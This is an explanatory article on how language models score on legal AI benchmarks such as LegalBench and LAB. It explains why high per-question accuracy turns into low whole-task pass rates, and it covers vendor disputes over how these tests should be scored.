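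The civil legal help test covers people whose problems appear in LegalBench only indirectly, through forum posts. The model has to help a person in one of six American states, not just classify the problem. According to EconoTimes, the 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria when they had to explain a legal concept, but only 30% to 50% when they had to name a suitable local service. Most referred people to national directories, leaving them to work out who serves their area. No model reached the 80% that Vals AI had set as the mark of a dependable first contact.

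### High scores on questions and low scores on assignments

Gemini 4 Argon scored much lower on LAB (27.08%) than on LegalBench (88.56%), mostly because a LAB task counts only if the model meets every criterion. It met 96.30% of the individual criteria, which is higher than its LegalBench score. But LAB has over 75,000 criteria for its 1,250 tasks, or about 60 each. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, and the chances were independent, it would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time. The actual rate is higher, presumably because failures cluster in the harder tasks.

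The same arithmetic applies to LegalBench. A lawyer whose work depended on ten independent judgements, each with an 88.56% chance of being right, would get all ten right about 30% of the time. A model can therefore score well on single questions and still often fail on a whole file, where it must also find the relevant documents and notice if one is missing.

The rankings also differ, which counting alone would not explain. Qwen 3.8 Max came first in the civil legal help test but is 49th on LegalBench. Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, came second on LAB in November with 25%. Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to LegalBench's two leading models, scored 5% in the same run. Yet Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' version of LAB in July, so the software around a model and the choice of judge may matter as much as the model's legal ability.

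LAB's pass rate also has defects as a measure of ability. Its criteria cover formatting as well as legal substance, so a memorandum with one formatting fault that a supervising lawyer could correct in a minute fails just like one that misses a ruinous clause. Thomson Reuters (2026), which promotes a rival test called CoCoBench, objects to scores based solely on yes/no criteria. It argues that a response can score well even if it cites a real case that does not support the point, or reaches a defensible conclusion but omits an important issue. Harvey and Thomson Reuters both sell legal AI, and each has an interest in its own test becoming the standard.
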